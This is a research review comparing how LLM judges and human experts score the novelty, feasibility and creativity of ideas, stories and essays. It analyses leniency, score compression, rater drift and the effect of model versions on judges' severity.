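In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists rated LLM hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers. The LLMs were not given the hypotheses in those papers. The more an LLM's hypothesis resembled the scientist's own, the more feasible and the less novel the scientist rated it. An increase of 0.1 in text similarity (maximum 1) was associated with a feasibility score 0.23 points higher and a novelty score 0.32 points lower on the nine-point scale.

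Part of this may reflect knowledge rather than bias, since someone who has tested a similar hypothesis knows it can be done. But the authors were also more willing to adopt ideas like their own even after the analysis controlled for their ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability, which looks more like a preference.

Either way, the effect can make an even-handed judge look biased. Suppose one method's hypotheses are 0.1 closer to the authors' own than another's, and a judge that hasn't been shown the authors' hypotheses treats both methods alike. The novelty gap will be about 0.3 points larger for the first method, because the authors rated its hypotheses lower.

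Seniority had a narrower effect. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to adopt the LLMs' ideas, but the two groups' quality ratings did not differ detectably. A panel's mix of senior and junior scientists may therefore matter more when raters judge an idea's overall appeal than when they judge its novelty or feasibility.

People are also inconsistent over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University each rated one human-written idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without being told they would see it again. The intraclass correlation between the two overall scores was 0.59. A researcher's score would have to change by more than 4.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 to stand out from ordinary inconsistency.

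The evidence that scientists became more lenient is weak, despite the paper's title. Scores for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on average (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01), and the rise was statistically significant only under some ways of removing outliers. The weights that scientists gave to originality, clarity and other criteria did not change detectably.

Even an uncertain shift in how people rate ideas can undermine a claim of progress. Zhang and colleagues used the first ratings to tune how their system selected ideas, and the second batch scored 0.29 points higher than the first. After they subtracted each researcher's change on the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16 points (−0.77 to 0.45). The correction is imprecise because it relies on one repeated idea per person, but without it the tuning would have seemed to work. A judge-human gap could also shrink between two rounds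 just because people rated the same ideas higher the second time.

Expertise made a much larger difference in a study of fiction. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas collected very short stories from about 60 people and 60 LLMs. Three groups then rated the stories' creativity on a five-point scale: two experts, who were psychology graduate students with creative writing experience; 96 non-experts recruited online; and three LLM judges.

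| | Human stories | LLM stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts' average | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| LLM judges' average | 2.41 | 4.26 |
| Judges minus experts | −1.17 | +1.93 |
| Judges minus non-experts | −0.04 | +0.61 |

The judges score LLM stories above human ones by 3.10 points more than the experts do, but by only 0.65 points more than the non-experts do. The non-experts rated 273 of the 431 stories, so differences between the samples may explain a little of this gap. Non-experts and LLM judges tended to give higher scores to stories with more unique words, while the experts preferred stories that were unlike the rest.

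The experts may not be a neutral standard. Nobody told them who had written each story, but they guessed correctly 94% of the time, so a dislike of LLM writing could have lowered their scores. The non-experts guessed correctly 81% of the time and still preferred the LLM stories. Two students are a very small panel, and the panels rated stories rather than research proposals. Still, if a paper had used only one of these panels, its conclusion about the judges would have depended heavily on which one.

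### When researchers carried out the ideas

Experts can share an error too. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 43 researchers carried out 24 LLM ideas and 19 human ideas from the study by Si and colleagues, spending an average of 103 hours each. Then 58 reviewers scored the resulting short papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell from the original ratings much more for the LLM ideas than for the human ones.

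The original scores did not predict which ideas would turn out well either. Overall scores at the two stages correlated at −0.09 for the LLM ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. There were so few ideas, and the scores were so noisy, that a moderate correlation could have gone undetected, but there is no sign of a strong one.

The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Reviewers who read a proposal often assumed that the method would work, and some said so. Those who read the finished paper could see that the method barely improved on a simpler one or needed too much computing, or that the paper lacked important comparisons. The researchers had also replaced planned human evaluations with automatic ones in six of the LLM projects, which made at least one of them less appealing. Leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions.

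If the later scores are the standard, the original reviewers overrated LLM ideas relative to human ideas by 1.35 points overall and 1.83 points on effectiveness. In the score equation, this is a rater-by-method interaction on the human side. A judge that reproduced the original scores exactly would have shown no judge-human gap, but it would have overrated LLM ideas by the same amounts. If it had instead scored them 1.8 points lower on effectiveness, it would have looked biased against them but been closer to the eventual results.

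The later scores are also human opinions, though better informed. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and such ideas take unusually few resources to test. The second group of reviewers didn't score feasibility, so the study can't show whether the first group overrated it.

### Reporting and correcting human scores

Because the choice of raters can change the result so much, a paper should name the group it compared the judge with. "Higher than three PhD students in the authors' research group" is more informative than "higher than humans". The paper should also report the raters' field and experience, their connection to the ideas, when they gave the scores and how many rated each idea. Large surveys need the same care in describing who took part. Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists, and 5,259 (about 5%) supplied usable ratings. The scientists who responded were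 similar to those who didn't in age, publications, citations and previous use of AI.

Agreement between people should appear beside agreement between people and the judge, but the two figures are often not comparable. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, three PhD students from the authors' group rated 20 ideas. The paper correlates individual students with one another, but it correlates the judges with the students' average, which contains less noise. If *k* people correlate with one another at $r_{HH}$ on average, and the judge correlates with their average at $r_{J\bar H}$, its typical correlation with one person is approximately

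$$r_{JH} = r_{J\bar H}\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\,r_{HH}}{k}}$$

The last column below applies this formula. Local novelty compares the idea with the papers given to the LLM that generated it, and global novelty compares it with papers found by searching the web.

| Criterion | Two people | Judge and three-person average | Judge and one person (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
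| Local novelty | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Global novelty | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The adjustment narrows the judge's lead on novelty and puts it further behind on quality. But with only 20 ideas, each of these correlations could easily be off by several tenths.

A judge can agree with people more than they agree with one another, so *Navigating Ideation Space* is too strict in treating agreement between experts as a ceiling. Two people disagree because both make errors, but a judge that made none would disagree with a person only because of that person's errors. If two people correlate at *r*, such a judge could correlate with each of them at √*r*. For global novelty, *r* is 0.14, so the judge could reach 0.38.

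A judge that passes the human figure may still be untrustworthy. Si and colleagues warn that an LLM judge may be more consistent than people because it relies on superficial features, which would make its scores less noisy but more biased.

Differences in strictness between reviewers are easier to handle if every reviewer scores ideas from each method. For 70 reviewers who had scored both LLM and human ideas, Si and colleagues subtracted each reviewer's average score for the human ideas from their average for the LLM ideas, which cancels out the reviewer's general strictness. The LLM ideas led on novelty by 0.94 points, compared with 0.80 when all the reviews were pooled, so lenient reviewers had not created the lead. A mixed-effects model or the many-facet Rasch model can make a similar correction when reviewers have scored different ideas.

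These corrections put the reviewers on a common standard, but they can't show whether that standard is too strict or settle differences in what people value. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as a lasting feature of creative evaluation rather than noise. If half of a panel rewards risky ideas and the other half penalises them, the average describes neither half, so it is better to compare the judge with each half separately.

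### Could the judge be right and the people wrong?

If experts barely agree about ideas and can overrate the ones that LLMs write, a judge that disagrees with their scores may not be wrong. Models can outperform experts at some forecasts. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two research ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. The test pairs came from papers published after the model's training data ended. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding papers was right 64.4% of the time on NLP ideas, well ahead of human experts.

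This is weak evidence for trusting a generous judge, though. The model had trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas with known results, whereas most LLM judges receive only a rubric. Picking the better of two ideas also doesn't measure leniency.

The evidence that could settle a disagreement depends on the criterion. For novelty, an earlier paper containing the same idea could settle it. Of the 298 reviews that Si and colleagues collected, 80 linked to existing work to explain why an idea was not novel. If a linked paper contains the idea, a judge that rated the idea highly original was wrong, even if other reviewers agreed with the judge. Failing to find such a paper is weaker evidence that the idea is novel, because the search may have missed one.

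Researchers can use experimental results as the reference for effectiveness. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas with known results from 724 benchmark leaderboards. But ideas that reach a leaderboard have passed some selection, so the collection probably contains few of the weak ideas that a lenient or compressed judge would overrate most.

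Checking a feasibility score requires someone to attempt the project with a fixed budget and deadline. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* reports some relevant problems, including an LLM idea that depended on a dataset that did not exist, but nobody compared these problems with the original feasibility scores. To test leniency directly, one could ask the judge and the experts for the probability that a qualified researcher could finish each project in three months. If the judge's answers averaged 80%, the experts' averaged 60%, and researchers finished 55% of the projects, the judge would have been too optimistic by 25 percentage points and the experts by five.

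## How far do LLM judges overrate novelty and feasibility?

LLM judges usually rate novelty higher than people do, mainly because they give middling or good scores to ideas that people consider weak. Few studies report the average gap. The clearest figure is about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but it covers one older model and has to be calculated from other published numbers. Studies show that LLM judges and experts often disagree about feasibility, but almost none show whether the judges score it too high.

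### How much higher the novelty scores are

The survey by Bao and colleagues is the largest comparison. It gave 6,749 scientists five hypotheses each, drawn from 26 LLMs, and asked them to rate each one's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it. This produced 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Before rating, scientists had to correctly answer a practice question on each of the three quality criteria. Three LLM judges used the same rubric: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before answering.

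The scientists' scores on each criterion formed a rough bell curve around the middle of the nine-point scale, while all three judges' scores clustered in the upper middle. The judges therefore scored ideas higher on average, but Bao and colleagues do not report their average scores. If the scientists averaged about 5 and the judges 6 or 7, the gap would be one or two points. This estimate depends on a guess at what "upper middle" means, and it does not separate novelty from the other criteria.

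Some of this gap may come from the scientists. They knew from the survey that AI had generated the hypotheses and that some might be intentionally weak. The judges' prompt did not mention AI and described the hypotheses only as ideas proposed from the same background as the scientist's own paper. Scientists who distrust AI may have rated the hypotheses lower because of their source, which would make the judges look more lenient than they were. This effect was probably small, since senior scientists' reluctance to adopt the ideas did not detectably lower their quality ratings, but only blind ratings could have ruled it out.

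*Is this Idea Novel?* provides more detailed figures, based on reviews of papers submitted to the 2022 and 2023 editions of ICLR, a machine learning conference whose reviewers scored technical and empirical novelty separately. The researchers started with 6,410 papers and kept those whose novelty scores differed by at most one point. They averaged each paper's scores and sorted the averages into five categories, from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative and novel). An LLM then condensed each paper into a short description of its problem, objective and approach. After further quality checks, 1,381 ideas remained, and the researchers tested seven LLMs on 277 of them. The models received each description with the rubric and the titles and abstracts of an average of about 25 related papers.

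The models gave mostly 3s and 4s. The paper does not report the average gap between their scores and the human scores, but the distribution of human scores limits what it can be. The table shows what the gap would be if a judge gave every idea a 3 or every idea a 4.

| Human score | Test ideas | Gap if the judge gives 3 | Gap if the judge gives 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | +2 | +3 |
| 2 | 60 | +1 | +2 |
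| 3 | 87 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | 81 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 34 | −2 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.21 | +0.79 |

A judge that gave only 3s and 4s would have an average gap between these two figures. If it gave equal numbers of each, the gap would be +0.29. So a model that preferred 3s and 4s was not necessarily lenient on average.

The published accuracy figures narrow this range for Llama-3.3-70B. They include an F1 score out of 100 for each category, which combines the share of the category's ideas that the model found with the share of its picks that were right. A judge that gave every idea a 4 would have an F1 of 45.3 for category 4 and a mean absolute error of 1.03. Llama-3.3-70B had 45.0 and 1.04, and its F1 for the other categories was never above 2.2. It must have given nearly every idea a 4, so its average gap was about +0.8. DeepSeek-R1 came close to this pattern, with 45.6 and 0.99. GPT-5 and o3 correctly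 identified more of the 2s and 3s, so their average gaps were probably smaller.

These gaps would be stronger evidence of leniency if people and models had used the same rubric. The reviewers used the conference's own scale, and the researchers created the five categories afterwards. Moving the boundaries between categories would change the average gap even if no reviewer or model behaved differently. The reviewers had also read complete papers with results, whereas the models saw a summary of the idea. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* found that people can score an idea differently once they have seen how it turned out.

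Some newer judges also give high scores for originality. In *Decoupled Analysis-Judging*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 200 responses to ten future scenarios on subjects such as antibiotic resistance and food safety. Each response identifies challenges, proposes solutions and develops one of them into an action plan. Two human evaluators scored the responses, with a reliability of 0.84. Four LLM judges also scored them: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus.

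Wang and colleagues had LLM judges score the originality of proposed solutions to social problems out of 16 points. The judges' scores clustered at the high end of the scale with every prompting method the researchers compared with their own system, including asking the judge to reason step by step. Heat maps of judge scores against human scores show this pattern, but they don't give an average gap in points. The originality of these solutions is also similar to, but not the same as, the scientific novelty of research proposals.

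### Weak ideas gain and strong ideas lose

The novelty results look more like compression than a constant offset. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, none of the seven models correctly identified any of the 15 test ideas in the "not novel" category. The sample is small, and a model that recognises 18% of such ideas would still miss all 15 about one time in twenty. But even that rate would make a judge of little use for filtering out unoriginal ideas.

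The models also had trouble at the top of the scale. Five of the seven failed to identify any of the 34 ideas that people scored at 5, the top category, and the other two had F1 scores of just over 5. This doesn't fit a judge that is simply one point too generous, which would give a 5 to every idea that people scored at 4 or 5.

The researchers had already removed the papers on which reviewers disagreed most, so disagreement among the reviewers is not a good explanation for the missed ideas. A quality check also removed ideas if the reviewers' reasons for their novelty scores relied on earlier work that was missing from the list of related papers, so the models did not lack the relevant literature.

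GPT-5's written explanations covered about 90% of the points reviewers made about what was already known, and 86% of their points about what was new. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because another LLM matched the arguments and GPT-5 made many more arguments than the reviewers did. Even so, GPT-5 often listed the right objections without giving a correspondingly low score.

The seven models' mean absolute errors were all between 0.93 and 1.04, higher than the 0.86 a judge would get by giving every idea a 3 without reading it. The paper nonetheless treats these errors as a sign that the models' scores were not drastically wrong. When most human scores are near the middle, mean absolute error is low for any judge that stays there too. The average F1 across categories avoids this problem by counting the rare extreme categories as much as the common ones. The best model's average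 F1 was 17.2, while choosing scores at random would average about 18.5.

Bao and colleagues found signs of compression in their judges too. They collected 5,000 pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had scored differently, and checked whether each judge's scores put the pair in the same order. The judge scored the two hypotheses separately, and a tie counted as a mistake. In another version, the judge saw both hypotheses and had to name the better one.

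| Judge | Novelty, separate scores | Novelty, direct choice | Feasibility, separate scores | Feasibility, direct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 61% | 41% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 55% | 40% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 53% | 36% | 58% |

The accuracies for separate scores look worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, probably because the judges often gave both ideas in a pair the same score. If Gemini was right on at least half of the pairs in which it scored the two ideas differently for novelty, it must have given equal scores in at least 40% of all pairs. The same calculation gives at least 18% for DeepSeek and at least 14% for o4-mini. A scientist saw a difference between the ideas in each of these pairs, and the judges had nine possible scores to choose from.

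Forcing a choice removed the ties, but the judges still disagreed with the scientists on 39% to 47% of the novelty pairs, so compression explains only part of the disagreement. Noise in the scientists' ratings must explain some of the rest, but not all of it, because a model that Bao and colleagues trained on such ratings reached 69% accuracy on novelty in biology.

The judges' scores were compressed into a narrow range and rarely included the extreme values that scientists often used. Telling the judges to use 1s and 9s where deserved widened the spread only slightly. Bao and colleagues also plot the judges' scores against the scientists' scores, and the judges' scores rise very little as the scientists' rise. This is weaker evidence of compression, because with correlations this weak, the same pattern would appear without it.

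For Wang and colleagues, the agreement statistics give a rough limit on how large an offset could be. They report the Pearson correlation (*r*) and quadratic weighted kappa, an agreement measure that penalises large differences more than small ones. When one judge and one set of human scores are compared, the two statistics are related by

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,r\,s_J\,s_H}{s_J^2+s_H^2+(\bar J-\bar H)^2}$$

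where $s_J$ and $s_H$ are the standard deviations of the judge's and the human scores, and $\bar J$ and $\bar H$ are their averages. If the averages and the spreads are the same, kappa equals the correlation. A difference in either one makes kappa smaller.

When the judges scored the responses directly, the correlation averaged 0.33 over the study's 20 criteria and kappa averaged 0.24. If we treat these averages as if they described a single criterion, two quite different explanations fit:

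- The judges' scores were as spread out as people's, but their average differed by 0.87 standard deviations.
- The averages were the same, but the judges' scores had only 43% of the human spread.

A smaller offset combined with milder compression would also fit the statistics. The offset on a typical criterion was therefore probably no more than about 0.9 standard deviations, but the statistics cannot show whether there was an offset or in which direction. Only the heat maps indicate that the judges' scores were too high, and the heat map for the proposed solutions covers only one of the 20 criteria.

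Compression limits what a fixed correction can achieve. Suppose a judge gives every idea in the novelty benchmark a 4, as Llama-3.3-70B nearly did. Subtracting 0.79 points would make its average match the reviewers', but every idea would then score 3.21. Ideas that reviewers gave a 1 would still be scored more than two points too high, and ideas they gave a 5 would be scored almost two points too low. The mean absolute error would fall only from 1.03 to 0.90.

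### Feasibility

Feasibility means different things in different studies. Bao and colleagues asked only whether a hypothesis could be tested. The experts in *Ideation Arena* compared whole research proposals, so they could also consider whether the proposed methods would work. A hypothesis can be testable in principle even if the project built around it has a serious flaw, so judges and people might agree on one question but not the other.

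*Ideation Arena* has the most evidence on feasibility. Its 14 LLM judges read the same pairs of proposals that the experts compared and predicted which proposal an expert preferred on each of five criteria. The table shows three of them. The row for two experts covers only the pairs that more than one expert judged.

| Agreement with an expert's vote | Novelty | Feasibility | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
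| Random guessing | 51.3% | 51.7% | 50.6% |
| Another expert | 54.4% | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| Average of the 14 judges | 63.0% | 58.4% | 64.8% |
| Best judge (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | 68.5% | 64.6% | 72.6% |

All 14 judges agreed with the experts least often on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%. Noisier expert votes probably do not explain this, because the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.6 percentage points lower on feasibility than on novelty, while the judges' average agreement with the experts was 4.6 points lower.

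*Ideation Arena* suggests that LLM judges struggle to recognise proposals that seem plausible but have weak methods. If so, they would overrate the feasibility of those proposals. But the votes would look the same if the judges underrated sound proposals that use unfamiliar methods, because they would pick the wrong proposal in either case. Pairwise verdicts also cannot reveal general leniency, because raising both proposals' scores by the same amount doesn't change which one wins.

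LLM judges don't always have more trouble with feasibility than with novelty. In direct comparisons by Bao and colleagues, the judges' accuracy was 56% to 59% on feasibility and 53% to 61% on novelty, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did five percentage points better on feasibility than on novelty. The study's narrower definition of feasibility may help, because a judge can often tell from the wording alone whether a hypothesis names measurable variables.

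Bao and colleagues also provide the only evidence here that judges' feasibility scores are too high on average, because the judges' ratings in general clustered in the upper middle of the scale. They do not give a separate figure for feasibility, so the gap could be larger or smaller than the gap for novelty.

People may rate feasibility highly, which leaves a judge little room to score it higher. In *HypER*, Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to generate medical hypotheses from sequences of related papers. They hired ten medical experts, at least three of whom rated each of 15 outputs on five-point scales. A third of the outputs came from valid sequences, and the rest came from sequences to which the researchers had added irrelevant papers. The hypotheses still averaged 4.22 for feasibility, compared with 3.88 for clarity and 3.21 for originality.

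The experts' scores averaged 4.22 out of 5, so a judge's average for the same hypotheses could be at most 0.78 points higher. A small gap in a sample like this would not mean that the judge is well calibrated, because it might give equally high scores to hypotheses that experts consider impractical.

Vasu and colleagues found that an LLM judge's scores correlated moderately with experts' scores on clarity (0.53) and impact (0.57). Agreement was weaker on originality and feasibility, with a reported rank correlation of −0.08. With only 15 hypotheses, the 95% interval around −0.08 runs from about −0.57 to 0.45, so the true correlation could be moderately positive. Vasu and colleagues suggest that LLMs may give more weight to fluency than to scientific grounding. These correlations cannot test that explanation or show whether the judge scored the hypotheses higher or lower than the experts did.

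### Where judges are no more generous than people

An LLM judge's average score can also fall below the experts'. In a separate automated comparison with GPT-4o, an LLM judge gave hypotheses from HypER an average of 3.01 for originality, 0.20 points below the experts' average. The two averages may come from different hypotheses, and the difference could easily be chance in such a small sample. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a large upward bias whenever an LLM scores originality.

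Creative writing is a much larger exception. In the story study by Ismayilzada and colleagues, LLM judges scored human stories more than a point lower than the experts did, but LLM stories almost two points higher. Averaging over both kinds of story would hide most of this difference. All the hypotheses in the survey by Bao and colleagues came from LLMs, so the positive gap it found may not apply to ideas written by people.

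Low agreement with experts can also make judges look worse than they are. In *Ideation Arena*, the average judge predicted an expert's vote more often than another expert did, by 8.6 percentage points on novelty and 4.6 on feasibility. The margins are uncertain because the judge-expert and expert-expert agreement rates come from different sets of pairs. But *Ideation Arena* concludes that LLMs cannot reliably reproduce expert preferences, and the same applies to individual experts.

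In Bao and colleagues' direct comparisons, the best result was o4-mini Deep Research's 61% accuracy on novelty, which is also about the rate at which conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better. The tasks are different, though, and the judges' choices changed substantially when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or asked which one was worse instead of which was better. The same judge may therefore do noticeably worse than 61% with a different prompt.

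### Direction and size by study

The table brings together the average gaps (judge minus human), including the earlier result on stories.

| Study | Criterion and scale | Judges compared with people | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Novelty and feasibility, 1–9 | Higher on average, with few extreme scores | Not reported; perhaps 1 to 2 points |
| *Is this Idea Novel?* | Novelty, 1–5 | Higher for weak ideas, lower for the strongest | About +0.8 for Llama-3.3-70B; probably less for GPT-5 and o3 |
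| Wang and colleagues | Originality, 0–16 | Clustered at the high end | Not reported |
| Ismayilzada and colleagues | Creativity of stories, 1–5 | Higher for LLM stories, lower for human ones | +1.93 and −1.17 compared with experts |
| Vasu and colleagues | Originality, 1–5 | Slightly lower, if the samples are comparable | −0.20 |
| Vasu and colleagues | Feasibility, 1–5 | Direction unknown | At most +0.78 |
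| *Ideation Arena* | Novelty and feasibility, pairwise | Direction unknown | Cannot be measured |

The gap for Llama-3.3-70B is about 20% of the distance between the lowest and highest scores. By the same measure, one or two points in the survey by Bao and colleagues would be 12% to 25%, and the gap for LLM stories is 48%, although it is measured against only two experts. Averaging these figures would not give a useful estimate of how lenient LLM judges are, because the studies differ in who rated the items, what they rated and how much of the quality range they covered.

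Of these studies of research ideas, only the novelty benchmark gives enough figures to calculate both the average gap between judge and reviewers and how that gap varies from weak to strong ideas. For a judge that gives nearly every idea a 4, the average gap can't be separated from that pattern, because it is positive only if the reviewers' average is below 4, as it was here.

The evidence on feasibility is much weaker. *Ideation Arena* measures agreement between choices, and the judge–expert comparison in HypER is a correlation, so neither can show an upward bias. The remaining evidence is the clustering of scores in the survey by Bao and colleagues, where the raters knew that AI had written the hypotheses. LLM judges may well overrate feasibility, but none of these studies measures by how much.

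## Does the gap appear with other judge models?

LLM judges from several model families score research papers and ideas higher than people do. But some judges score papers lower than people do, and in a large study of student essays nearly every judge was stricter than the human graders. The size and direction of the gap depend on the model, its version, the task and the criterion.

### What rescoring with other judges can show

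Researchers can test whether a gap belongs to one model by having models of different families, sizes and versions score the same items with the same prompt. If only one judge gives much higher scores than people do, the bias belongs to that model. If all of them do, LLM judges may be lenient as a class, or the human raters may be strict.

A study with one LLM judge can't show whether that judge is lenient, LLM judges in general are lenient, or the human scorer is strict. *The Single-File Test* (Cabezas Palacios, 2026) has this limitation. It compared Gemini's scores for videos of 68 small web applications with the author's own. Gemini's scores averaged 0.56 points higher overall, on a scale of about ten points, and 0.78 points higher for whether the application worked. The scales also differed slightly, because the author could give a 0 but Gemini's lowest possible score was 1.

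It is easier to compare two judges with each other than to compare either with people, because the human score cancels. For judges *J* and *K* scoring the same idea,

$$(X_{iJ}-X_{iH})-(X_{iK}-X_{iH}) = X_{iJ}-X_{iK}$$

A stricter human panel would widen both judges' gaps by the same amount, leaving the difference between them unchanged. So a study can show that one judge is more lenient than another even if its human ratings are poor, but it needs good human ratings to show that either judge scores too high.

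### Research papers and ideas

Among the tasks on which researchers have compared many models, peer review of papers is the closest to judging ideas. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested 12 LLMs on papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR. Most rated the papers higher than the human reviewers did, with large gaps in the Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, up to 2.43 points. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini rated them lower than the human reviewers did. Strict human reviewers can't explain this split, because more generous reviewers would have narrowed the gap for most models but widened it for these two.

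*Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) found larger gaps with open-weight models (ones anyone can download). Most of these models scored papers 3 to 5 points higher than the human reviewers did. They did worst on papers the reviewers scored low but did reasonably well on high-impact papers, which is what compression would produce.

Compression may be more widespread than leniency. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed the same papers with the same instructions. Their scoring patterns differed by provider, but the models used a narrower part of the scale than people did. The clustering that Bao and colleagues found also appeared in judges from three developers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), another version of their paper, attributes the judges' especially poor performance on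 novelty to this clustering.

Judges that compress scores can still have gaps in opposite directions, for example if one judge's scores cluster around 7 and another's around 4 when reviewers average 5.

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* compared several LLM judges with one another on ideas themselves. Its agreement statistics for feasibility, which include the consistency and absolute-agreement ICCs, all lie between 0.545 and 0.616, so differences between the judges' averages lowered the ICC by at most 0.07. A drop of that size would still allow the judges' averages to vary with a standard deviation almost half that of the ideas' quality. The study's human raters did not score feasibility, so the judges could all have scored it too high.

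### The essay-scoring audit

Sunkavalli's audit gives the most detailed account of how severity varies between judges. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the scores. The 12 judges came from four providers and scored each of the 977 Brazilian essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1000.

Only Llama 3.3 70B scored essays higher than people did, by 30 points. The other 11 judges scored them between 23 and 189 points lower, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest. The human scores are an uncertain reference because they came from essay-correction websites that published nothing about the graders, but the 219-point spread between the judges doesn't depend on them.

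Two trained raters had scored each of the English essays, which made the reference firmer. Eleven judges scored 1,400 of these essays in four sets, and every judge averaged lower than the trained raters on every set. Averaged over the sets, the shortfall ranged from 12% of the scale for the most lenient judge to 31% for the strictest. The two trained raters differed by no more than 1%. From these essays alone, one might conclude that LLM judges are too harsh.

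The judges' ranking by leniency also differed between the two sets of essays. Llama 3.3 70B, the most lenient judge of the Brazilian essays, was the fifth strictest of the 11 on the English ones. Among the judges that scored both sets, the rank correlation was only about 0.32. The prompts may explain part of this difference, since rewording the English instructions also changed the ranking.

The judges' severity was much steadier across essay topics within the Brazilian exam. Differences in their general severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores, while changes in severity from one topic to another accounted for only 1.0%. A judge's severity may therefore carry over between topics within one kind of task, but not to a different task with a different rubric.

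Updating a model can also change its severity. The table shows the change in the average score for the same Brazilian essays.

| Older and newer version | Change (points out of 1000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they had no consistent direction, even within the Sonnet line. If researchers scored one method's outputs with Sonnet 4.5 and another's with Sonnet 4.6, the update alone could create a difference of 133 points, about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores. Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one hosting service, so changes in the service's software may explain some of the shifts, but anyone using the judge would get different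 scores whatever the cause.

Researchers can check for such a shift by having both versions score the same items. In simulations, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but the 19-point change needed about 100. This check works only while the older version is available. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so only 11 judges scored the English essays.

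The audit also examined halo, a rater's tendency to let an overall impression influence the scores for separate criteria. Halo matters for research ideas because high scores for novelty and feasibility might come from one generous impression rather than two separate biases. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation between scores on different criteria that remains after a Rasch model accounts for the essay's quality and the rater's severity.

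In the pre-registered comparison, halo averaged 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for trained raters, but the two groups had scored different essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had the judges score two sets of English essays on the same criteria as the trained raters, and the judges showed less halo than the raters. The judges' median was 0.19 on one set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two raters, and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because the second comparison was not pre-registered. Asking for each criterion in a separate request roughly halved halo among six cheaper judges, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16.

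### Ratings of hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine LLMs they tested were more lenient than the median human rater. However, the task was rating hate speech, so leniency meant judging comments more harshly. The models answered ten questions about each of 70 social media comments, and more than 200 people had already rated each comment.

The models' severities ranged from −0.18 log-odds for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Compared with a rater whose severity is zero, GPT-5.4 had 1.2 times the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring categories, and Llama had 3.6 times.

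A model's developer was a poor predictor of its severity. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 differed in severity by only 0.08 units from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 0.58 from OpenAI's own open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B. Sachdeva and Boudol found similarly wide differences between models from the same provider in a test of 33 models. More capable models tended to be more severe, but the correlation between severity and a general capability index was 0.52, so capability accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

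This result is hard to apply to research ideas. The models didn't show a consistent preference for high numbers across the questions, which would make LLMs harsh on comments and generous to ideas. They were especially ready to label a comment hate speech, but generally less ready than their overall severity predicted to agree that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that safety training makes models apply the hate speech label broadly, which would have no obvious effect on how they rate a research proposal. The low essay scores are also hard to reconcile with a general preference for high numbers.

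### Gaps that differ by criterion

A judge can be lenient on one criterion and strict on another. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot that explains what the internal parts of a neural network do. Nine people, Claude Opus and GPT-5.1 rated its explanations from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. The table shows some of the gaps for explanations of an image-generating network. The last column compares GPT-5.1 with the expert raters alone.

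| Criterion | Claude Opus minus all raters | GPT-5.1 minus all raters | GPT-5.1 minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | +0.45 | +0.76 | +1.02 |
| Coherence | +0.75 | +0.78 | +0.98 |
| Faithfulness to the network's behaviour | +0.71 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| Factual correctness | +0.52 | −0.19 | +0.23 |
| Overall | +0.59 | +0.24 | +0.49 |

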